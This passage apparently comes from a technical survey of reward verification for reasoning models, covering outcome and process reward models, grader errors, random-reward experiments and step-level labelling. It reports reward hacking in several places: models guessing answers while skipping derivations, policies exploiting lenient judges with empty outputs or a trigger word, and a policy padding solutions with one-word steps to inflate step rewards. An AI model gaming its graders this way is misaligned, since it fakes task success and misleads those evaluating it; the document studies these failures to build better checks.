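Solution C to the pen problem contains two mistakes that cancel out, so any rule that checks only for £8 gives it full reward. An outcome reward model would have been trained on labels that also mark such solutions correct, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. With enough training data, it might still give C a low score, because C's method usually fails on other problems. Cobbe and colleagues believe that on small datasets, their verifiers fitted the correct answers before they learned to recognise sound reasoning.

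*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often current models reach answers by shortcuts. The team, at Alibaba, collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They defined a hacked solution as one that reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or recall. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, which the team used to calibrate a panel of three language models. The panel judged the full set without seeing the answer key, and no model judged its own work.

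The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among answers that earned credit, GPT-4.1 had the highest share of hacks, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the lowest, at 8.2%.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. It missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. This inference is weaker for models that rarely take shortcuts, because the panel has fewer hacks to miss and more legitimate solutions to flag by mistake. The experts also found that about 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with wrong reference answers or impossible conditions.

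"Hacked" also covers some valid reasoning. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until the product matched. The study counts this as a hack because the model avoided the number theory the problem was meant to test. But the answer is certain, since a number has only one prime factorisation. C differs because its steps are false.

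Better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores comes from an experiment that required three models to plan a proper derivation and allowed them to decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from correct answers that the models had not properly derived.

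In an appendix, Ren and colleagues suggest that training on final answers encourages this behaviour, because a guess that might earn a reward is better than giving up. They present this as a conjecture that would need a controlled training experiment to test. Their data fit it only loosely. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate, and OpenAI did not train it as a reasoning model, although it was also the weakest model tested. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts, as did Claude Opus until version 4.8, when its rate rose from 20.4% to 35.2%.

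### When the grader is wrong

A grader can also misjudge the answer itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. A grader can reject a correct answer (a false negative), as when a rule accepts only "£8" and the policy writes "800p", or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

When rules that compare answers with a reference make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of popular checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Programming tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because an incomplete set of tests can miss a fault. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, an automated attacker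 found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

Language-model judges also tend to be too lenient, and some accept responses with no content. Zhao and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, gave judges single symbols, such as a colon, and stock phrases that introduce a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. When the team trained a policy with a vulnerable judge as the reward, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

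Random errors do much less harm. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is then

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.1 and a right one gets 0.8. The difference, $J$, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. In theory, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to $J$, so learning stops when $J$ is zero and goes in the wrong direction when $J$ is negative.

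Experiments broadly support this. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions. In programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same value of $J$.

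The formula assumes that errors are independent of what the policy writes. Egashira and colleagues made a grader accept any response containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat whatever triggers the error.

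This favours rules over judges where both are possible, since a policy gains nothing from having a correct answer rejected. Developers can also combine the two. TinyV uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rule rejects. It improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed all information about correctness from the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

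| What earned the reward | Gain after 300 steps, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

In one model family, rewarding responses at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with uninformative rewards, and OLMo made substantial gains only when the rewards were informative.

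Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-toss result to clipping. While a token's probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, random upward and downward pushes cancel out on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes, and below 0.8 it removes the downward ones. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Clipping therefore affects it only when its ratio falls below 0.8, where the remaining pushes are upward, and this strengthens what the model already tends to write. The result can't be explained by most of the rewarded responses happening to be correct, because GRPO subtracts the group average, so most of the penalised responses would be correct too.

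In this model, one such tendency was to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its solutions included Python, and these were more accurate than the rest even though the model could not run the code. After training with random rewards, the share rose to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. With clipping turned off, random rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, although it rose or fell by chance in individual runs.

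Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination: the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to Gupta and Joshi, that study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated calculation problems, but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified network layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

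Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. A random reward can apparently strengthen a useful habit that the model already has and the prompt brings out.

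In these experiments, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models. The other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The experiments therefore do not show that correct rewards are unnecessary, but they do show that a higher score for a Qwen model on an older benchmark is weak evidence that a new reward works. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A convincing test would include a random reward for comparison, several model families, and problems written after the models' training data. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. Comparisons between algorithms on the same starting model, such as PPO and GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, are less vulnerable to these problems because the learned behavior and memorized text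 are the same for both.

### Tasks without an answer key

For tasks such as writing, where DeepSeek found no reliable check, the team relied on examples annotated by people and a short period of training against reward models. The team trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared each pair four times in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset to keep the reward model from favouring longer ones.

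A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For a medical query, one criterion might be whether the response recommends emergency care. This makes marking more specific, but both the judge and the rubric can be wrong. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% on medical criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the response had not actually met grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, this share did not grow. Yet judges who compared the responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts, so a more accurate judge had not made up for a poor rubric. Reference answers help in writing the criteria. Policies trained on rubrics written with them scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without them.

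Sometimes no program can compare a freely worded response with the reference answer. Methods such as VeriFree and RLPR then base the reward on the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after writing its own reasoning. On general questions, RLPR's score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, while a rule did so 61% of the time. The score can still be too low for a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

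If there is no reference answer, the policy's most common answer can serve as the reference. Most of the rewards can be correct even when this majority answer is wrong, because the other wrong answers usually differ from it and so correctly get no reward. In one experiment, 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the benchmark's problems may have been in the model's training data.

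Over longer training, the policy becomes more confident in its existing answers, including the wrong ones. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Some outside checking can prevent much of this. One method accepted a majority answer only if it came with a proof verified by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For one model, this gave an average of 35.40 across nine benchmarks, close to the 35.56 from training with the answer key.

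## Grading each step of the reasoning

An outcome reward gives the false division in solution C as much credit as the sound step before it. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. It takes the problem and the solution up to the end of step $i$ as input, and outputs a score $r_i$, usually between 0 and 1. A step is normally a line or a short paragraph. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search through unfinished ones, and to reward a policy during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in code, robotics and agents, but the method was first developed mainly in mathematics.

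### What a step score can mean

A step score can measure validity, value or progress. A step is valid if it is correct given the problem and the steps before it. Its value is the probability of reaching the right answer from that point, which the critic in PPO predicts. Its progress is how much it changes that probability. This change is $\delta$ in generalised advantage estimation.

The table applies these measures to solution C, using the critic's predictions from the PPO example. The last row is for a true but pointless remark that could have followed C's first step.

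| Step | Valid? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to count groups of three | Yes | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Writes 12 ÷ 3 = 6 | No | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Adds 2 and answers £8 | No | 1 | +0.7 |
| Remarks that 12 is even | Yes | 0.7 | 0 |

C's addition is invalid but scores highest on value and progress. The remark about 12 is valid and leaves a good chance of success, but it makes no progress. A step's value also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may notice that 12 ÷ 3 is not 6 and recover, so the same false step has a higher value for that model than for a weak one.

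Someone checking a finished proof wants to know whether it is valid. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that a program choosing which unfinished solution to continue can miss where a solution is heading if it looks only at correctness so far. Researchers sometimes use one measure in place of the other. For example, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) counts a step as correct or incorrect according to the change in score since the previous step, and C's addition would pass that test. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the term PRM for graders of validity and call predictors of eventual success value models. By that definition, many published PRMs are value models because of how researchers labelled their training data.

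### Labels from people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had people mark a model's solutions to GSM8K problems. The annotators saw the reference solution and looked for the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The second criterion is closer to value than to validity. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. After removing about 20% of the data because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

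Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a GPT-4 model wrote for 12,000 MATH problems. The OpenAI team asked labellers to mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and moves towards the solution. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, as the remark about 12 would be. When scoring solutions, however, the team counted neutral steps as positive, so the score mainly measured validity.

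Labelling at this scale is expensive, and a grader learns little from obvious mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore concentrated on solutions that their current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM replacing the labellers, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. Labellers usually stopped at the first mistake, since it is hard to say whether a step is correct when it builds on a false one.

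The usual training loss applies the outcome reward model's loss to every labelled step:

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of labelled steps and $y_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. If the grader gives 0.9 to C's first step and 0.2 to the division, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The addition contributes nothing, because it comes after the first mistake.

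Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. Taking the lowest step score instead made little difference.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that most PRMs score steps in isolation and leave their connection to the final answer vague. Their model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step did. The probability of a correct answer after $T$ steps is then

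$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-h(t)\right)$$

The product now means the same thing for every problem. But the training data treats every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is right, so C would train this model to accept 12 ÷ 3 = 6.

### The early comparisons with outcome feedback

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the model's final answers were wrong, and how often a solution with a correct answer contained a wrong step. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and submitted one, chosen by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

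| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
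| Fine-tuning on human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Fine-tuning on human solutions counts as process feedback because it teaches every step. Models trained with feedback on final answers alone got almost as many problems right with far less labelling, but more of their reasoning was flawed. The reasoning figures are noisy because they come from only 200 problems per system. They also depend on how mistakes are counted: the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

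The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the PRM because its predictions mostly matched the human step labels. They agreed with those labels 85% of the time, but with the model's own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than work out the answer. They warn that this may hold only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

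Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels. On 500 MATH problems with 1,860 solutions each, their PRM picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, well ahead of an outcome reward model, which barely improved on a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the team also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large PRM to label them, and found that step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

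These results conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome feedback performed similarly only on final answers, and they had about an eightieth as many step labels as Lightman and colleagues, whose curves show a small amount of process feedback doing about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback. The difficulty of the problems also matters. A GSM8K solution has few steps and a mistake usually spoils the answer, so the answer is a good guide to whether the steps are correct. Most attempts at a hard MATH problem go wrong somewhere, and a label of "wrong" does little to help the grader find the mistake. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

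### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) grades steps without human labellers. It defines a good step as one that can still lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from that step, and a program checks the answers. The step's hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the share of continuations that reach it, which is also how VinePPO estimates value.

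Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from A's first step, "12 pens make 4 groups of three", and six of them reach £8. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only one continuation had reached £8, the soft label would be 0.125, but the hard label would still be 1.

Hard labels therefore become more lenient as $N$ grows. If a false step leads to the right answer 10% of the time, the chance that it gets a label of 1 is $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate at $N = 4$ and less accurate beyond that. The 86% figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the training set's labels, because it came from a completer with 70 billion parameters, whereas the team built the training set with a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations.

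Soft labels avoid this problem but are imprecise. With eight continuations, an estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a grader that predicts a score and its uncertainty, then subtracts half the uncertainty from the score, so a score of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.2 becomes 0.7.

Labelling steps by sampling continuations takes a lot of computation. A six-step solution needs up to 48 continuations, and *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions, though it still considered this much cheaper than paying people. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces the work with a binary search. OmegaPRM tests the middle of a failed solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first error, so sixteen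 steps need about four tests instead of sixteen. The search assumes that a solution never recovers after an error, but solution C did. *SCAN* (2025) still names heavy computation and noisy labels as the two main difficulties with sampling.

### Testing the graders

Researchers used to test a PRM mostly by having it choose among finished solutions and counting the right answers. That test gives full credit for choosing solution C, because its final answer is right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests directly whether a grader can find errors. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, mostly to competition problems, and the grader must identify the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. For solution C, the grader would have to identify the division step.

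The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $a$ on solutions that contain an error and $b$ on solutions that do not:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A grader that approves everything has $a = 0$ and scores zero. On the MATH problems, *Math-Shepherd*'s grader approved 82.0% of the sound solutions but located only 18.0% of the errors, for a score of 29.5.

Even experts found the marking hard. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see reference solutions, but the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators, out of at most five, could agree. The discarded solutions may include some of the hardest cases.

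The marking also showed how common solutions like C are. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% had a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. These solutions came from 2024 models, but the steep rise with difficulty still undermines any method that infers the quality of a step from the final answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared sampled labels with the alternatives by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The last column gives the average accuracy when each grader chose the best of eight solutions.

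| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampling (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on the team's own sampled labels was the best at choosing solutions but much worse at finding errors than the one trained on human labels. A simple majority vote scored 66.2%, so none of the graders was much use for choosing. The difference between the two tasks makes sense if sampling measures a step's value, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from it. A false step can get a good label because the model completing the solution recovers from it or makes a second mistake that cancels it. The model can also fail after a sound step because the rest of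 the problem is too hard, which gives that step a bad label.

Both errors should grow with difficulty, and the results are consistent with this. The new sampled labels gave an F1 of 74.0 on GSM8K, the highest of the four, but 19.8 on Omni-MATH, where the grader located 12.1% of the errors and judged only 54.4% of the sound solutions to be correct. *Math-Shepherd* had reported that its labels beat PRM800K on MATH, but its test measured how well the labels worked for choosing solutions.

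To address this, the Alibaba team kept a solution only when sampling and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a grader trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Later work has not overturned the basic finding. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on automatic pseudo-labels had a very low F1, and the best overall result came from a model with extra step-level supervision. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) produces automatic labels without using success rates. It measures how far a step moves a model towards the known answer, and its labels consistently beat sampled ones on ProcessBench.

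### Graders that write a critique

The graders described so far read a step and directly output a number. A critique-writing grader first writes an assessment, as language-model judges do. For C's division, it might write that three sixes make 18, not 12, and then mark the step as incorrect.

General language models could already do this with a suitable prompt. When ProcessBench appeared, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and the best PRM tested scored 56.5. Since then, trained graders have nearly caught up. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, published this comparison in September:

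| Grader | Training for grading | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None, prompt only | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Outcome labels | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompt only | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None, prompt only | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampling and a judge | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | Sampling and a judge | 77.6 |

A model from 2024 still has the highest score. The table includes only two recent proprietary models, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do.

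TIPS, Fan and colleagues' method, trains a grader to check each step of a solution without using step labels. The grader writes an analysis, a verdict on each step and a verdict on the final answer, but GRPO rewards it only for the verdict on the final answer. Checking the steps helps the grader judge the answer, so training improves its step checking too. About 3,200 labelled solutions were enough to train the grader.

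The written analysis was essential. In one experiment with another 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the grader wrote an analysis and by 0.7 when it gave only the verdicts. Responses averaged about 1,800 tokens with the analysis and 48 without it. The method can also fail. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on final answers rose quickly, while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think that this weaker model found a shortcut, learning to tell whether a solution was wrong without locating the error.

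The gains were smaller on AgentProcessBench, which applies the same kind of test to agents that use tools. The main TIPS model located the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7% before training. An agent often fails because it never takes a necessary action, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Most graders read a solution only up to the step in question. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPRM* that this penalises steps that look like detours until later reasoning uses them. Their grader also reads the later steps, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8, only 1.5 points above the older GenPRM-7B. It had a larger lead, 74.6 to 67.4, on PRMBench, which covers a wider range of faults. On the part of PRMBench that tests whether a grader notices redundant steps, it led by 69.5 to 53.0. The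 drawback is that during a search, the policy has to finish each candidate solution before the grader can score its next step.

### A grader for proofs, and a grader for the grader

A proof has no final answer to look up, so its reasoning is all there is to grade. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critique-writing grader for this purpose. It lists the faults in a proof and then gives the whole proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the grader for matching them:

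$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the grader's score, $s$ is the mathematician's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 gets a reward of 0.5.

This reward has the same weakness as a check on the final answer. If a proof deserves 0, a grader can earn full reward by giving it 0 and listing faults that do not exist. The DeepSeek team therefore had mathematicians rate the critiques too, and trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing faults now lowered its reward. The average rating of the first grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier produced those ratings, so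 they are not independent evidence that the critiques improved.

The second grader, the meta-verifier, also let the team label new proofs without people. The first grader analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

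The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them in the same response. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%. A flawed proof worth 0 earns up to 0.24 if the self-assessment describes the faults accurately, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians who marked the results judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, they gave it 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The proofs they accepted in full had passed all 64 checks, and when they found a proof flawed or incomplete, the model had usually identified the real fault.

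## Using step scores as rewards in training

A grader that ranks finished solutions well can still be a bad source of rewards. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct final answers raised its accuracy on the MATH dataset from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a PRM's score for each step, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and fell further in later passes. When they added an outcome reward model's score instead, accuracy stayed at 30.6%, probably because such a model only estimates what the answer check already measures exactly.

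### Why summed scores pay for extra steps

PPO maximises the return, which is the total reward from a given point to the end of the response. Suppose a PRM gives step $k$ the score $p_k$, the response has $K$ steps, and the answer check adds $R$. The return from step $k$ is then

$$G_k = R + \alpha\sum_{i=k}^{K} p_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the step scores. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so every additional step raises the total, even a step with a low score.

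Suppose solution A to the pen problem has five steps, each scored 0.9, and solution B adds five repeated checks that also score 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$ and one point for the correct answer, A earns 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 and B earns 9 + 1 = 10. A version of D with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 earns 8.2, which is more than A earns, even though D's answer is wrong. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, leaves these differences unchanged. With a larger reward for correctness, a wrong solution only needs more padding to earn more than a correct one. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer 5 points. A would then earn 9.5, but a wrong solution with eleven steps at 0.9 would earn 9.9.

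Ranking with the same scores avoids this problem, because rankers usually multiply the scores or take the lowest, and extra steps cannot raise either result. A ranker also chooses only among solutions that the policy has already written, whereas training changes what the policy writes and can lead it to produce text that the grader overrates.

This happened in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later steps of a single word or an emoji. The PRM scored some of these later steps at only 0.12 to 0.20, but even they added to the total, which reached 146.42.

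Step rewards had worked in an earlier experiment. *Math-Shepherd* rewarded the policy at the end of each step and compared this with PPO using a single score from an outcome reward model.

| Model and test | Before PPO | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
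| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

The team limited sequences to 512 tokens and used very low learning rates, which may have given the policy little chance to learn to pad its solutions. The team also compared the step scores with a learned outcome reward model, not with an exact answer check. The grader was already becoming less useful for choosing among the policy's solutions. Before PPO, when it chose among 256 of Mistral's solutions, its choices were correct on 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, its choices were correct on 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote.

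### Paying for changes in the score

One remedy is to reward a step for how much it changes the score. The theory comes from work on potential-based shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, which Zhang and colleagues apply to reasoning in *Linking Process to Outcome*. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is any number attached to a state, such as an estimated chance of success. The shaped reward adds the change in potential to the original reward:

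$$R'(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) = R(s_k, a_k) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

Any policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original one. With $\gamma = 1$, the reason is that the additions telescope, meaning that all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \Phi(s_{K+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If every finished response has a potential of zero, this total depends only on the problem, so padding the response cannot raise it. For solution C, the changes of +0.2, −0.4 and +0.7 in the critic's prediction add up to 0.5, which is the final value of 1 minus the initial value of 0.5.

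Shaping can speed up learning, but the guarantee means it cannot change which solutions are best. The formula matches the form of $\delta$ in generalised advantage estimation, with $\Phi$ in place of the critic's prediction. From step $k$ onwards, the shaped return is $R - \Phi(s_k)$, the actual reward minus a prediction. PPO already computes such a difference using its critic when $\lambda = 1$. A PRM then helps only if it predicts better than the critic, or if the algorithm gives a step's immediate reward more weight than later rewards.

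Gao and colleagues tried a rule called Delta that subtracts in the opposite direction:

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k+1}$$

The last step gets no step reward, and the one before it gets its full score. The return from step $k$ is $\alpha p_k + R$, so each step gets credit for its own score and the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. This is true even though a step's own reward is higher when the next step scores lower. Unlike shaping, Delta can change which solution is best, because the total reward depends on the first step's score. The effect is small because that score cannot exceed 1.

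Their other rule, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything positive:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Bad steps reduce the reward, while good steps leave it unchanged. With both rules in place, accuracy on MATH was 31.4%, versus 30.6% with the answer check alone. So the rules prevented the collapse, but the PRM added less than one percentage point. Standardising the scores, another common practice, only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

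Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of the estimated chance of success as the potential. Each step's reward is then $\log(1-h(t))$, where $h(t)$ is the probability that the step makes the right answer unreachable. This reward is never positive, so extra steps cannot increase the total. But the final potential stays in the sum, so without an answer check the policy maximises the grader's estimate of the chance that the solution is correct. The 1999 guarantee does not ensure that this estimate is accurate.

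### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the same quantity in training that many rankers use, the lowest step score. In their method, PURE, the return from step $k$ is

$$G_k = \begin{cases}\min(p_k, \ldots, p_K) & \text{if } k \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } k > w\end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the position of the worst step. Steps up to that point share responsibility for it, and later ones have no effect on the minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

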